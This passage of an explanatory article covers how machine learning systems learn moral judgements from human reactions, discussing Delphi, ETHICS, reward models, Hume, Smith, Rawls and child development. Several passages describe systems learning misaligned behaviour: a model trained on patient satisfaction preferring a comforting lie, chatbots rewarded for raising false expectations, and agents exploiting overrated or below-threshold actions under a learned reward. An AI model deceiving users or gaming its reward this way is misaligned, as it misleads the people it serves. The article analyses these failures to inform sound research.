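# Learning moral evaluations from human reactions in machine learning

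## What it means to learn morality from people's reactions

People show approval of some acts and object to others in what they say, feel and do. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from data, have used records of these reactions to build systems that judge acts morally or follow moral standards themselves. This approach is appealing partly because nobody has managed to write morality down as a complete set of instructions, while reactions are plentiful and often cheap to collect. But a reaction can be sincere and accurately recorded and still be a bad guide to whether the act was right.

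"Reaction data" means any record of how people respond to an act or to a description of one. A "moral evaluation" is a judgement that an act is morally right, wrong, better or worse. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026) describes its subject as what is, or what people consider, right or wrong, just or unjust, virtuous or vicious. According to *Moral Development* (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026), most definitions include a concern with fairness and with other people's welfare and rights. Liking something is different from judging it morally. A student can resent a fair grade and enjoy an undeserved one, so a record of the student's mood would not show which grade was fair.

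Human reactions reach a computer in three main forms: verdicts, emotions and behaviour. To give a verdict, a person reads about an act and answers in moral words, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a system that learned from such verdicts. People may report emotions, such as anger or relief, or an instrument may infer them from a face or a brain signal. A dataset may record only an emotion's valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is to the person who has it. Behaviour includes a heart emoji under a post, a customer walking out, or a fine, and it is called a sanction when it rewards or punishes someone for what they did. A verdict is already a moral evaluation, even if a mistaken one, whereas somebody has to turn an emotion or an emoji into one.

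It also matters whether the person meant to teach. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common division between explicit feedback, which people give consciously and a system can use directly, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or a remark addressed to nobody in particular. An annotator, someone a developer asks (and usually pays) to label examples, gives explicit feedback, while a patient who bursts into tears gives implicit feedback.

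### Two doctors

Two patients have the same cancer, and their scans show that it has spread and needs treatment soon. One doctor explains this kindly and accurately, and the patient is distressed. The other doctor says the scan looks fine, and the patient goes home grateful. Suppose the hospital scores what each doctor did by how the patient feels on leaving the room, and trains a learning system on those scores. The truthful diagnosis gets a low score and the lie a high one, so the system learns to prefer the lie. Some medical traditions let a doctor soften or delay bad news, but few people would defend sending a patient home untreated and misinformed.

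The example is invented, but a study of real patients found a similar effect. In *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception*, Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues (2024) had 186 cancer outpatients in Sweden rate their doctor's empathy on a scale from 10 to 50. The 31 patients who had just received bad news gave a median score of 44, against 48 from the 155 whose news was neutral or good. The effect is small, and its cause is unclear. Patients may have blamed the doctor for the news, or the doctors may have concentrated on the message and paid less attention to the person, even though the bad-news consultations ran longer.

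*Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a 2015 randomised trial that held the doctor's manner steady. One hundred patients watched videos in which actors played doctors talking to someone with advanced cancer. The actors made the same number of empathetic statements and kept the same posture, but the message was more optimistic in one video. On a compassion scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the optimistic doctor scored 15 and the less optimistic one 23. Neither study involved lying, and both suggest that a doctor's rating partly depends on the news being delivered.

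One remedy is to wait before asking for people's reactions, which *RLHS* (2025) proposes for chatbots that advise people on decisions. Feedback on these chatbots usually records the user's immediate satisfaction, which can reward a chatbot for raising false expectations about how the decision will turn out. *RLHS* instead simulates what happens next, so that the user makes the decision and sees the outcome before giving a rating. In the hospital example, a rating taken six months later would reflect the lie if the cancer had become obvious by then, but it would not reflect any lie that the patient never discovered.

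Another remedy is to use the reactions of someone better informed. A nurse who has seen the scan knows what the deceived patient does not, and would probably be angry at the lie. But the same nurse may feel sad while the honest doctor breaks the news. A camera that logged only whether the nurse's expression was pleasant or unpleasant would record both reactions as unpleasant, without showing that the anger was about the doctor's conduct and the sadness was about the illness. The record therefore also has to show what each reaction is about.

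### From a reaction to a trained system

Supervised learning is the simplest way to use such records. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input with the answer the program should give, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions come close to those answers. Here the input x describes what a doctor did, and the answer y is the recorded reaction. A common method picks the function f that minimizes the average of (f(x) − y)². With enough data, the best f(x) is the average reaction to x.

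Suppose patients' reactions to what their doctors tell them are scored from −1 to +1, and honest diagnoses of grave illness average −0.6 while soothing lies average +0.7. A model that predicts these averages perfectly will score the lies higher. The error is in using patients' feelings as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for the quality of the doctor's conduct. Data from more patients would not correct this, because it would only make the estimates of their feelings more precise.

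To build a system that acts rather than only predicts, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions with higher rewards. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Metz and colleagues describe the version that relies on human feedback. At each step t the system is in a state s and takes an action a. There may be some true reward r(s, a), but nobody can write it down, so developers use people's feedback to train an estimate r̂, called the reward model. The system then looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r̂(s₀, a₀) + γr̂(s₁, a₁) + γ²r̂(s₂, a₂) + …, which uses the estimate r̂ in place of the true reward r. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Metz and colleagues add that in many settings a true reward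 function may not exist at all, especially where people's preferences are subjective and inconsistent.

Some experiments do not use a reward model. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), researchers rewrote situations from ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, as single actions and asked people to score how moral each action was. These scores were used directly as the reward for a program that repeatedly chose among the actions. The paper notes that reducing a complex moral judgement to one number is common practice, though human values remain hard to quantify.

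Turning people's reactions into a system's behaviour takes five stages. First, someone records the reactions, as when a hospital records how people respond to a doctor's conduct. Second, a model predicts how people would react to other acts. Third, someone interprets the predictions, deciding, for example, what a patient's gratitude shows about the doctor's conduct. Fourth, someone combines the reactions of people who disagree, such as a patient who wanted the truth and a family who did not. Finally, a system acts on the result.

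Interpretation is the easiest stage to skip, because a column of numbers labelled "reward" looks already interpreted. Metz and colleagues treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person giving it, including what they know and how tired they are, and find that current methods often leave this context out. In the two-doctors case the missing context is decisive, because the patient's gratitude is based on a false belief.

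### Why reactions might carry moral information

Engineers use feedback because, as Metz and colleagues put it, defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the problem itself. The idea predates current systems. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines learn to value human happiness as they read it from faces and voices. But the convenience of feedback is not evidence that people's reactions carry any information about right and wrong. The classic argument that they do comes from the sentimentalists, eighteenth-century philosophers who traced moral distinctions to feeling.

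David Hume held that people become aware of good and evil by feeling the pleasure of approval or the uneasiness of disapproval when they contemplate someone's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains the mechanism, which Hume called sympathy. An observer sees the outward signs of another person's feeling and forms an idea of it. Because the two people resemble each other, that idea takes on some of the liveliness of the observer's sense of self, until the observer has the feeling too. Hume did not count every resulting pleasure or pain as moral. The displeasure of facing an enemy's courage, for example, concerns one's own "particular interest". Sympathy is also stronger for people who are near or similar to the observer, while moral assessments stay fairly stable. Hume therefore argued that people correct their feelings by taking up a common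 point of view, which combines the perspectives of everyone who deals with the person being judged. For the lying doctor, that includes every patient who has to rely on the doctor's word, not only the one who went home happy.

Adam Smith revised Hume's account of sympathy in a way that fits the example even better. For Smith, observers imagine what they would feel in the other person's situation, which need not match what that person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* gives Smith's cases of people pitying a gravely ill infant or someone who has lost their reason, although neither feels the suffering that others feel on their behalf. A patient smiling over a false diagnosis is in a similar position. Because the two feelings can differ, Smith can treat reactions as themselves open to judgement. For Smith, a feeling merits moral approval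 if and only if a well-informed and impartial spectator would sympathise with it. Actual spectators often fall short of this standard because they are ignorant of the facts or have a stake in the matter.

Both philosophers thus give feeling a central place, but their standard is how people would react if they knew the facts and had nothing at stake. A dataset records only how people actually reacted, so a machine would have to infer those hypothetical reactions from the recorded ones. How promising that inference looks depends on what a moral evaluation is. Some scholars read Hume as saying that to call a trait good is to state the fact that it would cause approval in a suitable spectator. On that reading, a machine could in principle predict moral facts. Others take Hume to mean that moral evaluations only express feelings, which leaves no moral fact to predict. Rationalists of the period,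 such as Samuel Clarke, rejected the central role of feeling and held that moral standards are requirements of reason. They could still accept reactions as evidence if feelings track wrongness, but whether feelings do so is disputed.

### What children learn from reactions

Children acquire morality while surrounded by other people's reactions, so they are the closest precedent for machines that would learn it from such reactions. Sensitivity to others' distress appears very early. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, recounts a 1971 experiment in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's cry than at an older baby's cry, a computer-made cry or white noise of the same loudness. Six-month-olds near a crying baby seldom became upset themselves, but tended to lean towards the other child, gesture or touch. Monkeys can show this sensitivity too, since several rhesus monkeys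 stopped pulling a chain that brought them food once it also gave another monkey an electric shock. Dahl and Srinivasan report that by an infant's first birthday, families respond to the infant's helping and hitting with strong signals of encouragement or displeasure.

A simple theory, described in *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties*, is that people build morality out of these materials by association: they come to regard acts as bad because those acts accompany other people's distress, and as good because they accompany other people's pleasure. The psychologist James Blair proposed an innate mechanism that halts aggression when a victim shows distress. A child who learned only by association would resemble a program trained on valence, and would side with the lying doctor.

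Young children judge an act by more than whether it makes someone cry. In *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006) told stories to fifteen four- and five-year-olds. In one, Catherine pulls Sally's hair and Sally cries. In another, James wants Tammy's cookie as well as his own, Tammy eats her own cookie, and James cries. The children condemned the hair-pulling but did not object to Tammy eating her own cookie. A group of seventeen autistic children showed the same pattern. The teacher in the cookie story had said that anyone may eat their own cookie, but permission cannot explain the difference, because children still judged hair-pulling negatively when a teacher allowed it. The study used few stories and small groups, but the difference in the children's judgments was large. Leslie and colleagues concluded that children reason, consciously or not, about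 whether the distress is justified.

*Friend or Foe?* describes an experiment in which eighteen-month-olds saw someone destroy another person's drawing. Although the victim showed no emotion, the toddlers were more likely to help that person than someone who hadn't been wronged. So young children don't need to see distress to be concerned for a victim, and seeing distress isn't enough to make them condemn an act. The deceived patient is a similar victim, wronged but showing no sign of it.

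Children learn much of what they believe about right and wrong from what others tell them, which psychologists call testimony. Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017), in *The Impact of Testimony on Children’s Moralization of Novel Actions*, showed 120 seven-year-olds twelve pictures of aliens doing strange but harmless things, such as sprinkling blue water into a puddle, and asked whether each act was "wrong" or "OK". Some children heard that the act was disgusting, and others that it was angering. A third group heard neither but sat in a room that smelled of fart spray, and a control group got only the pictures. Either kind of testimony roughly tripled the odds of a "wrong" verdict compared with the control group. The smell had no significant effect, but the study does not rule one out, since the estimated odds were 1.86 times those of the control group (95% interval 0.77 to 4.47) and fewer than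 half the children in the smelly room rated the smell above the middle of the scale.

In a second experiment, thirty children heard reasons instead of emotions: the act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the person doing it, or was weird. Rottman and colleagues found that reasons had a stronger effect than emotions. Some of the new beliefs remained about three months later, though the children gave fewer "wrong" verdicts by then. Reasons that fit an act badly worked about as well as reasons that fit it. Children therefore learn quickly from testimony, and they learn errors as readily as truths, since none of these acts had a visible victim. The children also could not say where their beliefs came from. In the first experiment, about half of the explanations for "wrong" verdicts appealed to harm to others or to unfairness, and even in the group that heard about disgust, only 5.9% mentioned it.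 A developer who collects people's reasons along with their verdicts may be collecting reasons that people made up afterwards.

No single process seems to account for moral learning. Nichols finds that association explains only part of moral psychology, and an earlier handbook chapter, *moral learning* (2018), describes significant limits in habit learning, emotional attunement and statistical learning. Psychologists still disagree about whether reasons or emotions matter more. Children do not always follow adults' judgments. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even where adults have permitted it. Nichols also argues that a learner must already be equipped to use the input, which matters for machines. A child who hears "that's wrong" already minds when others cry and, by the age of four, can tell James's tears from Sally's. A program fitted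 only to patients' ratings starts with neither ability, so its data must contain whatever separates the two cases.

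## Learning from stated moral verdicts

The most direct way to record the difference between James's tears and Sally's is to ask people about it. An annotator who reads "telling a patient that the scan looks fine when it shows cancer" knows what the patient does not and can answer "it's wrong", so no one has to interpret the patient's smile. The best-known system built on such answers is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. The public sent its online demo more than four million queries, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Delphi's technology is now old, but it is still the best example of how learning from verdicts works and where it goes wrong, because its makers documented it closely and its critics attacked the whole idea behind it.

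### How Delphi learned

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the Delphi system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They assembled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing datasets. It contains about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations.

| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
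| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories that pair a moral action with an immoral one |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, offensive or harmless, reworded as acts of saying or posting something |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, straightforward scenarios with a right-or-wrong label |

The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of human judgments, because the team used templates to generate extra records from existing ones. For example, one template turned the rule about protecting feelings into the opposite statement, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The training data paired the original with "yes, it is kind" and the opposite with "no, it is kind". Other templates turned statements into questions or attached a situation and an intention to an action.

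Most of the judgements came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Jiang and colleagues describe these workers as mainly educated, white and American, but had to rely on the original datasets' papers for this information. Many of the situations came from Reddit. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), the main critique of Delphi, points to the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

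The team built Delphi from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that several of Delphi's makers had helped to train further on common-sense questions. Moral verdicts often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, judging a request that a child touch a live socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. The team then trained UNICORN on four passes through the Norm Bank, which took about 72 hours.

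Delphi takes a short text and returns a category and a phrase. For a situation, the category is good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual), and the phrase might be "it's rude". For a statement, the category is agree or disagree, and the phrase for "women cannot be scientists" is "no, women can". Small changes in wording can reverse the answer. Delphi returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child".

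### Why a perfect predictor reproduces a poll

Talat and colleagues write out the usual training objective for a system of this kind. Suppose the data consists of N pairs, each with a situation sₙ and the judgement jₙ that an annotator gave. The model assigns a probability p(j | s) to each possible judgement j after reading s. Training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

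L = −[log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)]

The less probability the model gave to an annotator's actual answer, the more that answer adds to the loss.

Suppose ten annotators read about a doctor who waits until after a patient's wedding to reveal a grave diagnosis. Seven answer "wrong" and three answer "okay". If the model gives "wrong" a probability of p, its average loss on this case is

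L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. Training therefore moves the model's prediction towards the share of annotators who said "wrong", just as training with squared error moves a prediction towards the average rating.

Talat and colleagues conclude that a model of this type can at best match a poll of the same population taken at the time. The formula has no term for whether the delay was wrong. The best prediction would still be 0.7 if the seven had misread the story, or if the three had seen something the others missed.

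A deployed system often leaves out how much people disagree. If it prints only its most probable verdict, "it's wrong" looks the same whether 51% or 99% of people would agree. Current chatbots seem to lose similar information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2024 finding about the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey on whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger language models closely matched people's average preferences, but their answers were almost deterministic where people's answers were a matter of degree. A test that uses the majority verdict as its answer key will not detect this, because a model that always sides with the majority gets full marks. Methods that keep the disagreement in the data apply when someone combines people's reactions.

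### How well models predict verdicts

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of items held back from training. It is a little unclear how they judged an answer right. In the main text, an answer is right if it matches the crowdworkers' labels. But according to a chart caption, human annotators evaluated 1,000 of the outputs, and in the methods section, three crowdworkers voted on whether each output was plausible. Voting could produce a higher score, since it is easier to accept an answer than to come up with the same one independently. The ambiguity probably matters little, since a separate experiment on the amount of training data gave 93.2% for the full dataset.

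In the same experiment, Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, or roughly 1,700. Using the full training set, a thousand times more data, added only 6.3 percentage points. Either the test items were mostly easy, or UNICORN already contained most of the knowledge needed and the verdicts mainly taught it which knowledge to use and how to phrase the answer.

General-purpose models scored lower than Delphi at the time. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 79.5%, and Jiang and colleagues took such results to show that developers need to teach morality explicitly. But GPT-4 had seen no examples of the task, while Delphi had trained on more than a million. The older GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, which suggests that part of the gap came from unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's style of answer.

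General-purpose chatbots can now predict ordinary moral verdicts about as well as the people who give them agree with one another, without special training on a collection of moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 items from ETHICS, dropping those that a reader could settle without moral judgement, and collected new verdicts from three annotators per item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88% to 89% of the items, and on 91% to 94% of those about everyday right and wrong. The models received instructions but were not trained on the annotators' verdicts. The annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time, so a model could not score much higher on this test. These results can't be compared directly with Delphi's 92.8% because the items and annotators differ, and all the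 human verdicts came from five people with broadly Central European backgrounds. Developers have since released stronger models.

### Putting a verdict predictor to use

One use is as a filter on a system that is pursuing some other goal. In Jiminy Cricket (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues took text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands to earn points, and marked which actions in them were morally good or bad. They then attached a verdict model, trained on ETHICS, to a game-playing agent. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of how many points command a will eventually earn in situation s, and let g(a) be the verdict model's probability that a is wrong. The agent chooses using a corrected value:

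Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − c, if g(a) is above a threshold τ;
Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a), otherwise.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty c is 10. Stealing a lantern would earn 5 points, but the verdict model gives it a 0.8 probability of being wrong, so its corrected value is −5. Opening a mailbox would earn 1 point and has only a 0.05 probability of being wrong, so its value stays at 1 and the agent opens the mailbox. The penalty gives the agent no reason to do anything kind. It also doesn't apply to any theft that the verdict model scores below 0.5, and an agent that earns points by stealing will tend to find such cases.

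Games of this kind are a harder test than a list of questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral abilities in *Beyond Verdicts* and found only one, by Hendrycks and colleagues, that made a model pick the morally relevant details out of a raw stream of information. In the others, the scenario's writer had already selected those details.

Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to choose among candidate sentences while another program wrote short stories. Annotators rated the resulting stories as more caring and fair than those the program wrote without Delphi, with no loss in writing quality. They also scored higher than stories from a version that simply preferred cheerful sentences, so the improvement was not due to cheerfulness alone.

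Verdicts can also replace the goal. In the experiment described earlier that used people's morality scores as a reward, the program had no goal except the scores, and it chose from 50 actions, few enough for people to score every one. A chatbot chooses among more sentences than anyone could read, so a predictor has to score nearly all of them. A system that searches for the highest score will then favour sentences that the predictor overrates. This problem arises with any learned reward, and it gets worse as the search becomes more powerful.

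### The case against machine verdicts

Talat and colleagues call models like Delphi "unsafe at any accuracy", so the higher scores of newer models do not resolve their objections. They first object that Delphi judges a phrase, which can be ambiguous. For example, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one. A phrase also leaves out most of the situation, and they cite a 2016 experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they acted in virtual reality than when they read a text.

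Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context and compared Delphi's verdicts with people's. Whenever added context moved people's verdicts, Delphi's moved in the same direction, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases. This shows that the model responds to details it is given, but not that it notices when a detail is missing. For example, "Telling a patient that the scan looks fine" sounds kind, but whether it is depends on what the scan showed, so a good adviser would ask. Only 3 of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed test whether a model can tell when it needs more information.

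Another complaint is that many of the judgements are not about morality. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, which are both health advice. Jiang and colleagues reply that they deliberately included a wide range of social norms, because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral rules and social conventions. That may justify including rudeness and funeral dress, but not health advice, which is neither a moral rule nor a convention. A filter built on such verdicts would treat drinking something unhealthy as the same kind of mistake as being cruel.

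A deeper disagreement is whether Delphi describes moral views or prescribes them. Its makers present it as a descriptive model of what certain people think. Talat and colleagues answer that a system that outputs "it's wrong" lays down a norm, whatever its makers intended. They add that the two purposes need different data, because a survey of opinion should find conflicting verdicts, while a moral code that contains them contradicts itself. In 2025 Jiang and colleagues repeated that they do not endorse the verdicts and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. That is a reasonable position for a laboratory model, but the critics are right that its outputs lay down norms. A descriptive output would read "most of our annotators would call this wrong". And when the 2025 paper uses Delphi to decide which sentence goes into a story, the verdict no longer describes anybody's opinion.

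Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight comes close because the ox has a weight and people's errors cancel out, but moral errors need not cancel. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgments from those places could learn it as common sense. Slavery lost support because people argued against the prevailing opinion, and a model fitted to that opinion would have left out their arguments. Talat and colleagues call deriving norms this way "populism without democracy", since it appeals to a majority that never debated or voted.

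#### Rawls's procedure and the hybrid systems

Jiang and colleagues defend their method by appealing to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls proposed a decision procedure for ethics that involves collecting people's judgements of many particular cases, then looking for principles that would account for them. Jiang and colleagues argue that Delphi carries out this procedure on a scale that was impossible in 1951. They add that starting from many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from rules the researchers picked.

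The resemblance is only partial. In his 1951 paper, Rawls asked for the considered judgements of competent judges, meaning reasonable people who had looked into the facts, felt certain and had nothing to gain from the answer. Such judges are close to Adam Smith's well-informed and impartial spectator, and very different from paid workers answering quickly about a one-line story. Rawls also wanted principles that people could state and examine, whereas Delphi's patterns are spread over 11 billion numbers.

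Rawls later argued that principles and judgements should correct each other, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues agree that verdicts alone are not enough, partly because Delphi's answers sometimes go against human rights. They tested this by combining 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answer went against the right in 1.3% of them, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the errors may reflect how the world treats these groups rather than how annotators think it should treat them.

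Delphi's researchers tried two repairs. For the first, they took 78,131 queries from the public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers. Training on the corrections lowered the two error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. The researchers decided only which topics needed more data, and the verdicts still came from a crowd.

The other repair, a hybrid system, adds explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it works as follows:

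1. A language model rephrases the sentence, and a parser splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the whole sentence, on each paraphrase and on each part.
3. Another model infers likely facts, such as that the person wants to protect someone. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", turn these facts into further verdicts.
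4. A solver discards verdicts that contradict the rest while keeping as many as it can, and a majority vote among those left gives the answer.

The hybrid scored 3.7 points higher than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public and 2 points lower on ordinary items from the Norm Bank. It also produces a graph of the verdicts and the conflicts between them, so a person can see which rule or part of the sentence led to the answer.

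These repairs answer some of the critique by reducing certain prejudices and giving people something specific to dispute. But the solver gives Delphi's verdict on the whole sentence three times the weight of a rule, so the crowd still counts for more than any one principle. Somebody also had to choose the rules, although Jiang and colleagues say that Gert's list only demonstrates the method and that other lists could replace it. Choosing between lists is a moral decision, and learning from the crowd was supposed to reduce the need for researchers to make such decisions. The public debate that Talat and colleagues want would have to take place before training and address which rules to include and whose verdicts to collect.

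#### Who answers for a verdict

Finally, the critique argues that the model makes it unclear who is responsible for a judgement. A crowdworker can answer for their own judgement, but once a model has combined thousands of them into a new one, the workers neither know about it nor control it, and the company that deploys the model can blame the crowd. European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but this is hard when the moral prediction is several layers deep in a larger system. Jiang and colleagues released their code and data, which helps people trace mistakes, but neither this nor any change to the model can settle who owes the injured person an answer.

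Talat and colleagues would rather not give machines moral judgement at all. They think AI systems can be safe without any model of ethics, as a seat belt is. This approach works well for a product with one job but is less convincing for an assistant that handles whatever its users ask. Snoswell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent has to do some moral reasoning on the spot unless its developers can foresee every ethical consideration it will meet and resolve the conflicts in advance.

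### What agreement does not prove

A model whose verdicts match people's almost perfectly may be responding to what makes acts right or wrong, or it may have learned which words usually go with "wrong". In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors argued that current tests cannot tell these apart. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, they use "moral performance" to mean producing morally appropriate outputs and "moral competence" to mean producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

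Training data drawn from most of the internet probably includes the standard dilemmas along with the standard answers, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would judge an unfamiliar case. Haas and colleagues therefore call for new scenarios, and for tests that change one fact at a time. For example, the verdict on a lie to a spouse should change if the lie turns out to be part of a surprise party, but not if it was told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

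Of the 69 evaluations in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, all but one score verdicts, and 52 compare them with a reference answer. Only 10 assess whether a verdict is reasonable, even though reasonable people often disagree about moral questions.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) comes close to the test that Haas and colleagues describe. The researchers had a language model rewrite 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" without changing the underlying conflict, then asked four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is about as often as verdicts changed when a model was asked the same question twice. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changes to the instructions, such as asking for the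 explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, leaving the answers in agreement only about two-thirds of the time.

The tested models are no longer current, and human readers may also be swayed by who tells a story. But whether a model gives its explanation before its verdict has no bearing on who was at fault. If the verdict depends on that order, a model that scores well with one set of instructions may not do so when a product's prompt is worded differently.

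Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the pessimism about LLMs' moral reasoning is excessive. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* revisits a benchmark in which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Leading models' free-form answers had covered only about 70% of these points. When asked to write such lists themselves, the models included between 84% and 89% of the philosophers' points, along with many considerations that the philosophers had left out. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, so the dispute is not about whether verdicts are enough.

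The result shows that models can name what matters in a dilemma when asked, but it is weaker evidence that they weigh those considerations well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 86% on the list-writing task, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84%, yet Llama's free-form answers covered only 54% of the philosophers' points. Either small models know far more about ethics than their free-form answers show, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or any long list of sensible considerations will match most of a philosopher's list.

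A model's stated reasons may also be unrelated to what it chooses. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all used the language of the most advanced stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt wording. Some models gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose.

Machidon and colleagues compared annotators' reasons with models' by asking both why they had reached each verdict. In one item, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' was "morally wrong" (57%). In these items, the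 models also cited broken promises much less often than the annotators did.

The annotators did not agree much with one another either. When they chose the moral principles behind a verdict on everyday wrongdoing, the overlap between two people averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 between a person and a model. So a model's reasons differ from a person's only somewhat more than another person's would. But the models differ from people in the same direction, with an overlap of 0.69 among the three leading ones. Agreement among several models on a verdict is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people.

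The toll booth example shows a limit of training on verdicts. Both reasons for rejecting the driver's excuse produce the same label, "unreasonable", and the cross-entropy loss compares only labels. A model that learned to label any sentence containing a theft "unreasonable" would get this item right but mislabel the next one, where the driver of a stolen car has a good excuse.

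## Learning from the feelings people report

Some researchers ask people only how pleasant a situation is, rather than asking for a moral verdict, and train a model to predict the answers. They leave the inference from "pleasant" to "good" for later. Asking about pleasantness makes the annotator's job easier, since people who disagree about why lying is wrong will usually agree that toothache is unpleasant.

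### Ranking situations by how pleasant they are

The utilitarianism task in the ETHICS dataset works this way. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced the dataset and named the task after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Crowdworkers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, judging as a typical American would. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone eats something because it looks tasty and finds it sour. The scenario ranks higher if the person eats an apple than if they eat a Tide Pod, a capsule of laundry detergent. Other workers later ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers dropped those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

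The best model of 2020 picked the more pleasant scenario in 81.9% of ordinary test pairs and 67.4% of a harder set, where guessing would get 50%. Freire and colleagues later found much of this ability in an OpenAI model that had not been trained on the task. The model turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its meaning. They found the direction along which the scenarios' embeddings varied most, and used the human rankings only to learn which end was pleasant and where to put the cut-off. That one direction gave the right answer for 73.9% of pairs, close to the 74.6% that BERT-large, an older model, got after training on the whole task. With 300 directions, the figure rose to 81.8%.

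So models learn a good deal about what people find pleasant just from ordinary text. Freire and colleagues also cite a 2023 result of 88% for GPT-4, which received instructions but no training on the task. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models. The models reached a weighted F1 score (a related measure) of 0.87 in English and scored lower in each of five other languages.

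### Turning comparisons into a score

The raw data here are comparisons, because people agree more often about which of two things is more pleasant than about how many points out of ten each deserves. To get a score out of them, a model assigns every situation x a number U(x), called its utility, and converts the gap between two utilities into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

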